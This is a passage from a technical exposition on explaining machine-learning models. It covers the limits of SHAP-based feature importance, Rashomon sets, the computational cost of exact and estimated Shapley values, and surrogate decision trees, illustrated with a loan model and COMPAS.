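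Published scores do not always use the removal method that their definition specifies. Covert and colleagues define SAGE with conditional removal but compute it with marginal removal, because sampling from the conditional distributions is difficult. In *Efficient SAGE Estimation via Causal Structure Learning*, Luther, König and Grosse-Wentrup (2023) argue that the marginal version is unsuitable for drawing conclusions about the population, and they estimate the conditional distributions instead.

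Scores of different kinds also disagree on real data. *Comparative Evaluation of Machine Learning Models for Predicting Donor Kidney Discard* (2026) compares mean absolute SHAP with the importance scores built into four types of model. The two top-ten lists shared nine features for logistic regression and for random forests, but only six for XGBoost, a tree ensemble. XGBoost's built-in top ten included two medication variables that were not in SHAP's.

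### A zero score for a feature that the model uses

Scientists often use mean absolute SHAP to decide which features to study further, and sometimes which to drop. Dropping a feature is safe only if a score near zero means that the model hardly uses it. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) prove in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* that a score near zero does not guarantee this when the method uses marginal removal, as most SHAP software does.

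In the main example, all the data lie on a ring in a plane, with one feature along each axis. The function's value changes with feature 1 on the ring, yet the SHAP value of feature 1 is zero at every point of the ring, so its mean absolute SHAP value is also zero.

This happens because marginal removal combines one point's value of feature 1 with another point's value of feature 2. Many of these combinations lie in the hole of the ring or outside it, where there are no data. The function's values there can exactly cancel the effect of feature 1 on the ring. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found such values by linear programming, which works because SHAP values are linear in the function's values. They required the SHAP values of feature 1 to be zero on the ring and maximised the function's difference between two points with the same value of feature 2.

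They found similar examples on small grids, and one of that size is easy to check by hand. Let each feature take the value −1, 0 or 1, and let the data consist of four equally common cases: (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The model is

f(x) = x1 · (1 − 4·x2²)

On all four cases the output equals x1. For the case (1, 0), the output is 1. If the method reveals x1 first, it averages the output over the values of x2 in the data. Half of these are 0, which gives an output of 1, and half are 1 or −1, which gives −3. The expected output therefore falls from 0 to −1, so x1 contributes −1. If the method reveals x2 first, the expected output stays at 0 and then rises to 1 when x1 is revealed, so x1 contributes +1. The average of the two contributions is zero. The other three cases also give zero for x1, so the method attributes the output entirely to x2, even though the output equals x1. This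 happens because the method uses the output of −3 from inputs such as (1, 1), which never occur.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues then prove that the function ignores a feature over the extended support if and only if the feature's SHAP value is zero at every point in that set. The extended support contains every combination of the values that each feature takes on its own, which in the small example means all nine cells of the grid.

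If a function does not depend on feature i, the feature's SHAP value is clearly zero everywhere. The proof of the converse starts by writing the SHAP value as A − B, where A averages the expected outputs when feature i is known and B averages them when it is hidden. B cannot depend on feature i, so if the SHAP value is zero on the whole extended support, A equals B there and cannot depend on feature i either. The hard part is to show that different functions always give different A, and that every A that does not depend on feature i comes from a function that does not depend on it. Together, these results imply that the original function does not depend on feature i. The argument fails on the ring because A and B are equal only there, not on the whole extended support.

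In practice scores are rarely exactly zero, so a second theorem covers small ones. Suppose a model has d features and an output between 0 and 1, and the analyst both computes and averages the SHAP values over artificial inputs whose features are drawn independently. If a feature's mean absolute SHAP value is at most ε, then some function that ignores the feature differs from the model by less than d²ε in mean squared error over the same inputs. With 20 features and a score of 0.0001, the bound is 0.04. But a function that always outputs 0.5 also ignores the feature, and its error is at most 0.25, so with 20 features the theorem is informative only for scores below 0.000625.

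The repair is to shuffle each column of the table separately before running the usual SHAP software and averaging the absolute values. In the small example, shuffling raises the score of x1 from 0 to 0.5. A third theorem gives a similar guarantee for KernelSHAP, the most popular method of estimating SHAP values, with an added term for sampling error. This guarantee holds even if KernelSHAP approximates the true SHAP values badly.

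However, x2 also scores 0.5 after shuffling, although the outputs on the four real cases can be computed without it. The repair prevents false zeros, but it can keep features that matter only for impossible inputs. The guarantee also applies only to the average over shuffled inputs, so the error on real cases may be larger if they make up a small part of those inputs. Bhattacharjee and colleagues do not recommend SHAP as a first choice for eliminating features, since better methods exist. Their deliberately constructed counterexamples prove that false zeros are possible, but not that ordinary training often produces them. In the scientific studies they reviewed, most researchers concentrated on the top of the ranking, where a false zero does harm only by keeping a feature off the list.

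### Direction and interaction

A ranking does not show whether a high value of a feature raises or lowers the output. If the loan model favoured high debt instead of low debt, every score in this section would be the same. *φ-Table* adds that a feature may have no single direction, because its importance can come from interactions or from effects that differ between regions. In the earlier example of two coins, where the outcome is 1 when they differ, each coin has a mean absolute SHAP of 0.25, but heads on the first coin raises the output half the time and lowers it the other half.

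Defenders of SHAP reply that the individual values, before averaging, contain the missing information. A beeswarm plot shows these values. *Standard audiogram classification from loudness scaling data* (2025) uses one for a model that classifies hearing tests. Each dot is one record, its horizontal position is the SHAP value, and its colour is the feature's value. In such a plot of the loan model, the dots for low debt would all lie to the right of zero and those for high debt to the left, which would show the direction of debt's effect.

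The plot is less helpful with interactions. The dots for low debt would lie at 0.04, 0.08 and 0.29. This spread shows that the effect of debt depends on something else, but not that the applicants at 0.29 are the high earners with an unfavoured postcode. For the two coins, both colours would appear on both sides, which correctly indicates that neither coin alone pushes the output up or down. The Shapley value counts interactions, so it gives each coin half of the variance, while the first-order Sobol index gives both coins zero. But a feature that acts alone can have the same Shapley value as one that acts only in combination with others.

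*φ-Table* uses mean absolute SHAP only to select features. It then fits a simpler statistical model to the original model's outputs to describe the direction and uncertainty of each selected feature's effect. However, a linear summary cannot give a meaningful direction for a feature whose effect has no stable direction.

### Importance across equally accurate models

All these scores describe one trained model. Another model may be just as accurate but use different features, like the formula that uses landlines instead of income in the town. If both formulas are wrong about one resident in ten, the bank's formula has a model reliance of 4 on income and 1 on landlines, while the other has a model reliance of 1 on income and 4 on landlines. Both have a model reliance of 2 on debt.

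Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which four witnesses describe the same event differently. Fisher and colleagues define a Rashomon set as all the models of a chosen type whose expected loss is at most ε above that of a reference model. They report the lowest and highest reliance on a feature within the set, a range they call model class reliance. If the highest value is low, no accurate model of that type relies much on the feature, and if the lowest value is high, every accurate model of that type relies on it heavily.

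Fisher and colleagues applied this to COMPAS, a proprietary system that scores defendants' risk of reoffending in the United States. Outsiders could not query it, but journalists had published its scores for defendants in Broward County, Florida. They used 3,373 of these records to study models that predict the COMPAS score for violent reoffending. Their reference model had a reliance of 1.09 on race and sex together, and of 2.78 on age, number of prior offences and whether the charge was a felony. Across all models with a loss at most about 10 percent higher than the reference model's, reliance ranged from 1.00 to 1.56 on race and sex and from 1.77 to 3.61 on the other three features.

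They conclude that race and sex play at most a modest part in the COMPAS score. This conclusion assumes that at least one model in the set relies on these features as much as COMPAS does, including through proxies missing from the data. They acknowledge that the number of prior offences may also act as a proxy for race, because arrest rates differ between groups. Shuffling race while leaving the number of prior offences unchanged does not measure this indirect influence.

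A feature ranking from the single best model can differ greatly from one based on the whole set of near-optimal models. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) compares the two for small decision trees using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, around 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. On a diabetes dataset, the ranking from the best tree agreed fairly well with the ranking from at least 10,000 near-optimal trees, with a tau of 0.71. On a bank dataset, tau was −0.22. Using the best 100 trees instead of only the best one raised it to 0.64, so an analyst may not need the whole set.

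Correlated features account for some of the disagreement. *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (2026) describes a simulation with 1,000 strongly correlated features, of which each model could use ten. Across the 1,000 best models found, features 599 and 600 had similar importance and were nearly interchangeable. A single model would have made one look essential and the other irrelevant.

Retraining the same type of model can also change the ranking. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) ranks the features of 100 models trained to predict credit card default. Features at the top and bottom kept nearly the same rank in every model, but the ranks of those in the middle varied. If a bank tells an applicant which criteria matter most, the applicant can therefore put some trust in the first few, but the position of a feature in the middle of the list may depend on the training run.

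## The cost of computing Shapley-based scores

To compute a feature's Shapley value, an analyst compares the expected output with and without the feature for every subset of the other features. The loan model has eight such subsets for each feature, few enough to check by hand. A model with 21 features has 2²⁰ (more than a million) for each feature. Each additional feature doubles the number.

Each expected output also takes many queries, because marginal removal usually draws the hidden values from a background dataset, a sample of real cases, with one query per case. With 21 features and 100 background rows, the scores for a single applicant require about 210 million queries, or three and a half minutes at a million queries a second. At that rate, computing mean absolute SHAP over 10,000 applicants would take 24 days.

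If the model could be any function, an exact calculation must include every subset, because each has some weight in the formula. Faster exact methods therefore use the structure of a particular type of model, and fast methods that work for any model give only estimates.

### Trees and other models with useful structure

Written as a decision tree, the loan model first tests income. If income is high, it tests debt, and if debt is also high, it tests postcode. Two of the four leaves approve the loan, one for applicants with high income and low debt, and the other for those with high income, high debt and a favoured postcode. Each input reaches exactly one leaf, so the model's output is a sum of functions, one per leaf. By the additivity axiom, a feature's Shapley value for the model is the sum of its Shapley values for these functions.

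*From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (Nadel and Wettenstein, 2025) gives a formula for when an input reaches each leaf. We can compare the applicant who has high income, low debt and a favoured postcode with a reference applicant who has none of these. Known features take the first applicant's values, and hidden features take the reference applicant's. The input reaches the low-debt leaf exactly when income and debt are both known. It reaches the favoured-postcode leaf exactly when income and postcode are known and debt is hidden, because that leaf requires high debt, which only the reference applicant has.

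Suppose an approving leaf requires p features to be known and q to be hidden. Each of the p features scores 1/(p · C(p+q, p)), each of the q features scores −1/(q · C(p+q, q)), and all others score zero. Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n.

| Leaf | Income | Debt | Postcode |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income, low debt | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| High income, high debt, favoured postcode | 1/6 | −1/3 | 1/6 |
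| Sum | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

Repeating this for all eight combinations of income, debt and postcode in the reference applicant and averaging the results gives 0.458, 0.083 and 0.083, the same values that the six orders of revealing the features gave. The calculation never lists the subsets, so its running time depends on the number of leaves.

The best-known algorithm of this kind is TreeSHAP, which Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) introduced in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*. Tree software already offered a score called gain, which is quick to compute and measures the total reduction in training loss from all the questions about a feature. But gain can fall when a model relies on a feature more. In the paper's example, two small trees predict a disease from fever and cough. The second tree adds extra risk for a cough, yet cough has a lower gain there than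 in the first tree.

The original TreeSHAP uses no reference applicant. If a feature is hidden, the calculation follows both answers to a question about it, in proportion to the training cases that went each way. Doing this for one subset at a time would be slow, so TreeSHAP sends all the subsets down the tree together:

1. At each question, the subsets that contain the feature follow only the applicant's own answer. The subsets without it follow both answers, with the training proportions as weights.
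2. The algorithm records the total weight separately for each size of subset, because the Shapley formula gives different sizes different weights.
3. If a path asks about the same feature twice, the algorithm undoes the earlier step for that feature before applying the new one.
4. At each leaf, it takes every feature on the path in turn and compares the weight that arrives with the feature known and with it hidden. The difference, multiplied by the leaf's value, goes into the feature's score.

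With the shortcut, the running time for T trees with at most L leaves each and depth D grows as TLD². *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) puts the time without it at TLM2^M for M features. For 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 features, the shortcut reduces the number of steps from about 10³⁸ to roughly 100 million. Lundberg and colleagues report explaining a model of this size in 0.08 seconds. *Linear TreeShap* (2022) removes one of the two factors of D, which helps with deep trees.

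*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) warns that TreeSHAP has two versions, this path-dependent one and one that uses marginal removal, and that they give different scores whenever features are correlated. The path-dependent version also differs from conditional removal, although its proportions reflect some of the correlations. In the town where landlines and high incomes coincide, the landline gets credit under conditional removal but none under the path-dependent version, because the tree contains no question about it.

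Marginal removal used to be slower for trees because the algorithm compared every applicant with every background row. But at each leaf, a row affects the result only through which answers on the path it matches, and many rows match the same ones. Nadel and Wettenstein use this to explain three million rows against five million background rows, with 127 features, in 162 seconds on an ordinary processor and 16 seconds on a graphics processor. The best earlier method took 44 minutes.

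Causal structure can shorten the sum too. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (Witter, Parafita and colleagues, 2026) divides an outcome in the world, such as repayment, among its causes. If employment affects repayment only through income, then fixing both has the same effect as fixing income alone, so the two subsets need only one calculation. The number of distinct calculations for d variables ranges from about d to 2^d, depending on the causal graph. These values measure something different from the scores for f, and computing them requires a causal model that a bank may not have.

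### Scores are easier to explain than decisions

*On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) classifies the problem by type of model, way of hiding features and distribution of the data. In the table, "hard" means that no polynomial-time algorithm exists unless P = NP. With a fixed baseline, hidden features always take the values of one reference case.

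| Model | Marginal removal or fixed baseline | Conditional removal |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, linear regression, or tree ensemble that outputs a score | Polynomial time | Polynomial time if the features are independent, NP-hard on a finite dataset |
| Tree ensemble that outputs a class | Hard | Hard |
| Neural network | Hard | Hard |

Computing Shapley scores with conditional removal is therefore NP-hard even for one decision tree on a table of real cases. Any single conditional average is easy to compute, since it needs only the rows that match the known values. But the matching rows change from subset to subset and depend even on features that the tree never uses, such as the landline, so the formula for separate leaves no longer applies. An investigator who wants conditional scores, perhaps to look for proxies, will usually have to accept approximations, even for models whose marginal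 scores can be computed exactly and quickly.

The difference between the two kinds of tree ensemble is more surprising, because the trees may be identical. Marzouk and colleagues prove this difference using 3-SAT, the problem of finding values for yes/no variables that satisfy a list of m clauses. Their ensemble has one feature for each variable and an extra feature that acts as a switch. Each clause has its own tree, which votes 1 if the clause holds and the switch is on. Another m − 1 trees always vote 0, so the majority is 1 only if all the clauses hold and the switch is on.

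They then explain the output for the input in which every feature is 1, with hidden features set to 0. Each subset of known features is now a candidate solution, and going through all the subsets tries every candidate. Revealing the switch adds 1 if the candidate works and 0 otherwise. The switch's Shapley value is therefore positive exactly when the clauses have a solution, so a fast method for computing it would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

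The switch's Shapley value would be easy to compute if the same ensemble returned the number of votes instead of the majority. The number of votes is a sum over trees, so the switch's Shapley value would be the sum of its values for the separate trees, which are easy to compute. The majority vote applies a threshold to the number of votes, so its Shapley values can't be added up across trees in this way.

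*Additive Models Explained* (2025) finds the same gap for models that add up one curve per feature. Computing SHAP for their scores takes polynomial time if each feature has a limited list of values, but computing it for their classifications is intractable. Even a smooth transformation of the score can make SHAP hard to compute. Marzouk, Bassan and Katz (2025), in *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*, cite a proof that SHAP is intractable for a single sigmoid neuron with yes/no inputs, which is the same function as a logistic regression. The model's probabilities are therefore hard to explain exactly, even though its log-odds are a weighted sum and easy to explain.

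A bank with a tree ensemble can therefore explain its credit score exactly, even if nobody can do the same for its approvals and refusals. But the two explanations can disagree. Suppose a score gives 10 points for high income and 1 point for a landline, and the bank approves anyone with at least 10 points. Having a landline then raises the score without ever changing the decision. A customer without a landline who asks why the bank refused her would learn from the score's explanation that not having one counted against her, even though it had no effect on the refusal.

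### From single cases to a global score

Marzouk and colleagues also prove that global values are tractable for the models in the first row of their table, but they define the global value differently than analysts normally do. They average the signed Shapley values over the population, so positive and negative values cancel. With marginal removal and independent features, the result is zero for every feature. In the loan model, for example, income's positive values for high earners cancel its negative values for low earners. With conditional removal, the average is zero even if the features are correlated. The average is more informative with a fixed baseline, where it shows how far each feature moves applicants' outputs, on average, from the reference case's output.

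Mean absolute SHAP avoids the cancellation, but the theorem does not cover it. On a finite dataset it requires one local calculation per row, so it is tractable whenever the local values are. For a tree ensemble that outputs a score, this takes seconds or minutes. For a neural network, the local calculation is difficult and must be repeated for every row.

SAGE estimates a global score directly. The analyst draws a random order, reveals the features one by one and records how much each reduces the loss. The variance of the estimate is inversely proportional to the number of orders, but conditional removal means that every step requires a lot of computation. Luther and colleagues skip steps in which the feature adds no information about the outcome to what the revealed features provide. They learn a graph of the dependencies once and use it to find these steps. On twelve synthetic datasets,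 the share of running time saved was about equal to the share of steps skipped.

The proof that the skipped contributions are zero assumes that the model is the best possible predictor, which makes the method riskier for auditing. If repayment were random, the graph would connect no feature to it, and the method would give every feature a SAGE value of zero, hiding income's negative score.

### Exact values and proven bounds for neural networks

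Two recent lines of work look for neural networks that are easier to explain than the worst case. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* starts from models represented as tensors, or tables with any number of dimensions. The loan model's outputs form a 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 table. For 60 features the table would be far too large to store, but a tensor train represents it as a chain of small tables, one per feature, whose product gives any entry. Computing exact SHAP values for a tensor train takes polynomial time. With many processors in parallel, the time grows only as a power of the logarithm of the problem's size. Decision trees, tree ensembles that output scores and linear models can all be written as tensor trains.

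Some neural networks can also be converted to a tensor train. In a binarized network, all weights and all signals between neurons are +1 or −1. Computing SHAP for such networks is hard even if they have only one hidden layer, so limiting the depth does not help. Limiting the width, the number of neurons in a layer, makes the time polynomial. The conversion takes time proportional to R^W and to a polynomial in the other quantities, where W is the width and R is the largest number of matching inputs that a neuron needs before it outputs +1. If R = 5, R^W is about ten million for a width of 10 and about 10⁷⁰ for a width of 100, so the result helps only with very narrow networks.

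*Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) instead computes lower and upper limits on the true value and narrows them step by step. It uses bound propagation, a technique from neural-network verification that passes a range of inputs through the layers and calculates a range that is sure to contain every output. This gives a lower and an upper limit on what a feature can add to any subset in a large group, without trying the subsets one by one. If the limits are too far apart, the algorithm splits the group according to whether the subsets contain some other feature.

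On the loan model, with the same two applicants as in the leaf calculation, the method would start with limits of 0 and 1 on income's Shapley value, because revealing income adds between 0 and 1 to the output. It would then split the subsets by whether debt is known. Those with debt known have half of the total weight, and income adds 1 to each, so the value is at least 1/2. The method would split the rest by whether postcode is known. Those with postcode known have 1/6 of the total weight, and income adds 1 to each of them and nothing to the others. Both limits are now 2/3, which is the exact value, and the method reaches it without considering the landline.

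Boetius and colleagues tested this on neural networks trained on tables of data, with 100 background rows. They computed exact values for up to 25 features, which have about 34 million subsets, in a median of 316 seconds. Plain enumeration was faster up to 20 features but ran out of memory beyond that. For a network with 60 features, they bounded every value to within 10 percent of the network's output in 13 seconds. These bounds are too wide for a full ranking, since an equal share of the output among 60 features would be less than 2 percent each. On three datasets with fewer than 60 features, the method failed to find tight bounds.

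The largest exact calculation was for a network that recognises handwritten digits. Boetius and colleagues divided an image into 64 squares, which have more than 10¹⁹ subsets, and computed the values in 34 seconds. They could do this because the network's output was constant over large groups of subsets. They hid a square by making it black, and most of such an image is already black, so the problem was probably much easier than the number of subsets suggests.

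All these times are for a single case. At 316 seconds per case, computing mean absolute SHAP over 10,000 cases would take more than five weeks on one graphics processor. For now, exact values are more useful for checking faster methods than for replacing them.

### Estimates from samples

The simplest estimate averages a feature's contributions over randomly chosen orders instead of all of them. It is unbiased (right on average), and its typical error falls with the square root of the number of orders sampled, so halving the error takes four times as many orders. In the example with six orders, postcode's contribution is 0, 1/8 or 1/4, with a mean of 0.083. With 100 random orders, the standard error would be 0.009, about a ninth of the score. Reducing it to 0.001 would take about 8,700 orders.

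KernelSHAP uses each sample for all the features at once by fitting a linear model with one coefficient per feature. Each data point is a subset of the features, along with how far knowing those features moves the expected output from its starting value. The coefficients must add up to the total change in output. If the model is fitted to every subset, and a subset with s of the n features has weight 1/(C(n, s) · s · (n − s)), the coefficients are exactly the Shapley values. KernelSHAP fits the model to a random sample of the subsets instead.

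*Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (Musco and Witter, 2024) improves the choice of rows. KernelSHAP favours very small and very large subsets, without a firm theoretical basis for doing so. The paper's version, LeverageSHAP, first picks a subset size, with all sizes equally likely, and then picks a random subset of that size. On eight datasets, its squared error was roughly half that of the standard KernelSHAP software. Both programs also draw each subset together with its complement, which in LeverageSHAP reduced the squared error by a factor of about four or more.

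Musco and Witter prove that a number of evaluations on the order of n log n is enough for LeverageSHAP to satisfy, with high probability,

‖φ̃ − φ‖² ≤ ε γ ‖φ‖²

Here φ is the list of true Shapley values, φ̃ is the estimate, and ε is a tolerance the analyst chooses. The quantity γ measures how badly a sum of separate feature effects fits the model's outputs. It is zero for an additive model and large when interactions dominate. An analyst does not know γ in advance, so she cannot use the theorem to determine how accurate her estimate is. In the paper's experiments, errors did grow with γ. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) has since shown that on the order of n log⁴ n samples suffice for KernelSHAP and n log² n for LeverageSHAP.

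Regression estimates have a small bias. Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, remove it by splitting the samples. They fit a tree ensemble to one part, compute that ensemble's Shapley values exactly, and use the other part to correct for the difference between the ensemble and the model. With 40 evaluations per feature, their typical error relative to the overall size of the scores was 1.2 percent, compared with 2.1 percent for LeverageSHAP, 3.0 percent for KernelSHAP and 3.8 percent for sampling orders.

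However, researchers can measure such errors only where they know the true values. For datasets with 30 or more features, Witter and colleagues explained random forests, a choice that probably favoured an estimator built from trees. When Boetius and colleagues used their exact values to test the estimators on neural networks, LeverageSHAP again did better than KernelSHAP, but the tree-based estimator's results varied widely between datasets.

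*ShapleyOG* (2026) compares estimators on problems with up to 111 features, using 4,096 or 8,192 evaluations. With 111 features, there are more than 10³³ possible subsets. On that problem, with 4,096 evaluations, the highest reported error was more than a thousand times the lowest, so the choice of estimator can greatly affect the error when there are many features.

Averaging over many applicants does not remove these errors from mean absolute SHAP. If a feature's true score is zero, noise makes some estimates positive and others negative, and taking absolute values makes them all positive. If the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.01 per applicant, the feature gets a global score of about 0.008, however many applicants the analyst includes. The analyst can reduce this error only by taking more samples per applicant.

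Rare combinations are a problem here too. Suppose the clauses in the 3-SAT ensemble have 60 variables and only one solution, in which 30 variables are true. The switch's Shapley value is then positive but below 10⁻¹⁸, and any feasible number of random orders will almost certainly give an estimate of zero. The absolute error is negligible, but the relative error is 100 percent. Musco and Witter note that guaranteeing a small relative error is NP-hard in general.

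## Surrogate models

A surrogate model is a complete rule that an analyst fits to the outputs of the model under study and keeps simple enough for people to read and apply by hand. By contrast, effect curves and importance scores describe features one or two at a time, so the reader still has to work out how they combine into a decision.

The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a set of inputs, which may be real cases or invented ones.
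2. Run the model on them and record its outputs.
3. Fit a readable model to those outputs as if they were real outcomes. It may be a decision tree, an additive model or a rule list (if-then rules in a fixed order, where the first one that applies decides).
4. Run both models on fresh inputs and measure how closely they agree.

That agreement is called the surrogate's fidelity. For decisions, it is the share of cases on which the two models agree. For scores, it is usually R-squared, the share of the variance in the model's scores that the surrogate reproduces. Fidelity is separate from accuracy, since a faithful surrogate of an inaccurate model makes the same mistakes.

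Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, write the general task as choosing the surrogate g that minimises

L(g, f) + λR(g)

Here L measures how much the surrogate disagrees with the model f, and R measures the surrogate's complexity, for example by its number of leaves. The analyst sets λ, the weight on complexity.

### Different rules with the same fidelity

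Several short rules come close to the loan model:

| Surrogate | Applicants it gets wrong | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse everyone | everyone the model approves | 62.5% |
| Approve if income is high | high earners with high debt and an unfavoured postcode | 87.5% |
| Approve if income is high and debt is low | high earners with high debt and a favoured postcode | 87.5% |
| Approve if income is high and the postcode is favoured | high earners with low debt and an unfavoured postcode | 87.5% |
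| Tree that asks about income, then debt, then postcode | nobody | 100% |

Three of these rules have the same fidelity but use different criteria. An applicant who wants to know whether her address matters would conclude from one rule that it does and from the other two that it doesn't. Comparing their fidelity cannot show which is right, and all three are incomplete.

The complexity penalty breaks the tie, but for a reason unrelated to the model. Written as a tree, "approve if income is high" has two leaves and the other two rules have three each, so the formula always ranks it first among the three. If the penalty per leaf is between 1/16 and 1/4, the formula ranks it above even the exact tree, and the explanation omits both debt and postcode.

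An analyst who adds questions one at a time and stops as soon as fidelity stops rising would also stop after the question about income. No second question raises fidelity above 87.5 percent, but adding a third raises it to 100 percent.

A surrogate's fidelity also depends on how it is measured. The best additive fit to the loan model's outputs has an R-squared of only 73 percent, because it misses the variance due to interactions. But approving everyone with a fitted score above 0.6 reproduces every one of the model's decisions. This rule is equivalent to a simple points system that gives two points for high income and one each for low debt and a favoured postcode, and approves applicants with at least three points.

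*REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) measures fidelity separately for each leaf, which shows the analyst where a criterion is missing, although not which one. The rule "Approve if income is high" matches the model for all low earners but only 75 percent of high earners. In the tree for "income and low debt", fidelity is 50 percent for high earners with high debt.

A surrogate can match a model's outputs without using the same criteria. This was the issue in a dispute over COMPAS, a system that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, found that it depended on race as well as on age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and that age and criminal history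 are correlated with race. A linear surrogate may then need race to match the scores even if COMPAS never uses it. This reply addresses only the charge that COMPAS uses race as an input. The scores may still differ between groups, and equally faithful surrogates can give conflicting results about that as well.

### The choice of inputs

A surrogate's fidelity depends on the population used to measure it. In the town where landlines and high incomes coincide, a rule that uses landlines instead of income has perfect fidelity to the loan model. If the analyst instead draws each feature independently, the rule's fidelity falls to 62.5 percent, no better than that of a rule that refuses everyone.

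The population also affects which criteria seem worth including. Suppose nine in ten applicants had low debt, with income and postcode as before. "Income" and "income and low debt" would then each match 97.5 percent of decisions, and "income and favoured postcode" only 77.5 percent. Neither of the better rules includes postcode, although the model still uses it in the same way.

There are often too few real cases to build a reliable tree, because each question divides the data. After three even splits of a dataset of 303 heart patients, fewer than 40 remain in each branch. In the mid-1990s, Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* introduced TREPAN, a method that generates artificial cases matching all the answers on the path so far and uses the neural network to classify them. In their experiments, it used at least 1,000 real and artificial cases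 to choose each question.

TREPAN expands the tree at the leaf where this could improve fidelity most. For each leaf, it multiplies the share of cases that reach the leaf by the share of those cases on which the tree disagrees with the model. In the loan example, after the question about income, this gives 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125 for high earners and zero for low earners, so TREPAN would next look for a question that divides the high earners. TREPAN also allows questions of the form "Do at least m of these n conditions hold?" The tree for the loan model then needs only two questions, one about income and one about whether the applicant has at least one of low debt and a favoured postcode.

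Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four datasets. Its trees averaged between 9 and 12 questions and agreed with the networks on 86 to 96 percent of test cases. On the heart data, the network classified 84.5 percent of patients correctly and the TREPAN tree 81.8 percent. Two standard methods that learned trees directly from the patients' records reached only 71.0 and 74.6 percent. A tree can therefore be more accurate when it imitates a network, probably because the network can label as many cases as TREPAN needs.

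TREPAN draws each feature of an invented patient from that feature's own distribution, so it can create combinations that never occur. Marginal removal has the same drawback. In the town example, such combinations would help, because testing the loan model on low earners with landlines would show that it uses income. But with a trained network, some of the tree's questions may describe the network's arbitrary behaviour on impossible patients.

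Surrogates can also change when the analyst draws a new sample. Each of the three short rules for the loan model is wrong about one eighth of applicants, but not the same eighth. In a random sample, the best rule is the one that happens to have the fewest applicants it gets wrong. Apart from ties, each rule is best in a third of samples, even when a sample has a million applicants. Three analysts who follow the same procedure could therefore publish three different explanations of the same model.

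Allowing a third question solves the problem here, because a tree can then match the model exactly. After 40 random applicants, the chance that "approve if income is high" still matches every decision is below 0.5 percent. Boix-Adserà (2024), in *Towards a theory of model distillation*, proves a general version. Distillation means replacing a complicated model with a simpler one that approximates it. If the simpler type of model can match the original as closely as one likes, the number of inputs needed for an error of at most ε, with a probability of failure of at most δ, grows only as log(1/δ)/ε, whatever the size of the original. The theorem does not bound computing time. When no perfect match exists, the number of inputs can be much larger, and Boix-Adserà cites two studies in which distillation needed a lot of data before repeated runs gave the same surrogate.

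### Finding the smallest tree

A surrogate tree with thousands of leaves is hardly more readable than the model it replaces, so analysts want the smallest tree that is accurate enough. Koch, Strassle and Tan (2023), in *Properly learning decision trees with queries is NP-hard*, show that finding such a tree is NP-hard even when the analyst can query the model on any input, has random examples from the population, and knows that a small tree reproduces the model exactly. The problem remains NP-hard if she accepts a tree of that size that is wrong about a small, fixed share of cases.

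The proof starts from an NP-hard problem about graphs, which consist of points joined by lines. The task is to choose the fewest points such that every line has at least one chosen end. Koch and colleagues turn each point into a yes/no feature and define a model that outputs "yes" exactly when the features switched on are the two ends of a line. A tree can test the chosen points first, because if all of them are off, the output must be "no". The fewer points needed, the smaller the tree can be. The rest of the proof magnifies the resulting difference in tree size and constructs a distribution of inputs on which a tree that is too small makes many mistakes. Anyone who could find the smallest trees quickly could therefore solve the graph problem quickly.

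Accepting a somewhat larger tree does not help in the worst case. Koch, Strassle and Tan (2024), in *Superconstant inapproximability of decision tree learning*, prove that the problem stays NP-hard even if the tree may be twice the necessary size, or any other fixed multiple of it, provided the permitted error is small enough. The best general algorithm, from 1989, takes n^O(log s) steps, where n is the number of features and s is the number of leaves in the smallest tree. With 100 features and 16 leaves, that is about 100 million steps if the constant in the exponent is 1. The tree it returns may also have up to n^O(log s) leaves, which could make it too large to understand.

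Both results allow any distribution of inputs, including contrived ones. If every combination of yes/no features is equally common, an algorithm that uses queries finds a tree of the right size in almost polynomial time. Methods such as TREPAN avoid the difficulty by choosing one question at a time, but they do not guarantee the smallest possible tree.

The 2023 paper also concluded that even subexponential-time algorithms were unlikely. That conclusion depended on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which has since been refuted, but the NP-hardness results still hold.

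### Compiling a forest into one tree

Some surrogates match the model on every possible input. For example, a majority vote of the three short rules for the loan model always gives the same decision as the model. High earners with low debt or a favoured postcode get at least two votes, other high earners get one, and low earners get none. Written as three trees, the rules form a small forest with eight leaves, while the exact tree has four.

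Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer (2020), in *Born-Again Tree Ensembles*, look for the smallest single tree that makes exactly the same decisions as a forest. They prove that finding it is NP-hard, whether size is measured by depth or by number of leaves. Even checking whether a proposed tree is exact is NP-hard. For example, a one-leaf tree that always answers 0 matches the 3-SAT ensemble from the previous section if and only if the clauses have no solution, so checking this tree means deciding whether a solution exists.

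Their algorithm uses the thresholds in the forest's questions to divide the space of inputs into cells. The forest's decision is constant within each cell. A region is a box made up of neighbouring cells, and the algorithm finds the shallowest tree for a region as follows:

1. If the forest makes the same decision in every cell of the region, a single leaf is enough.
2. Otherwise, consider the ways of dividing the region in two at a threshold, and find the shallowest tree for each part.
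3. Choose the division that makes the deeper of the two trees as shallow as possible, and add one to its depth.
4. Store the answer, because the same region can come up again.

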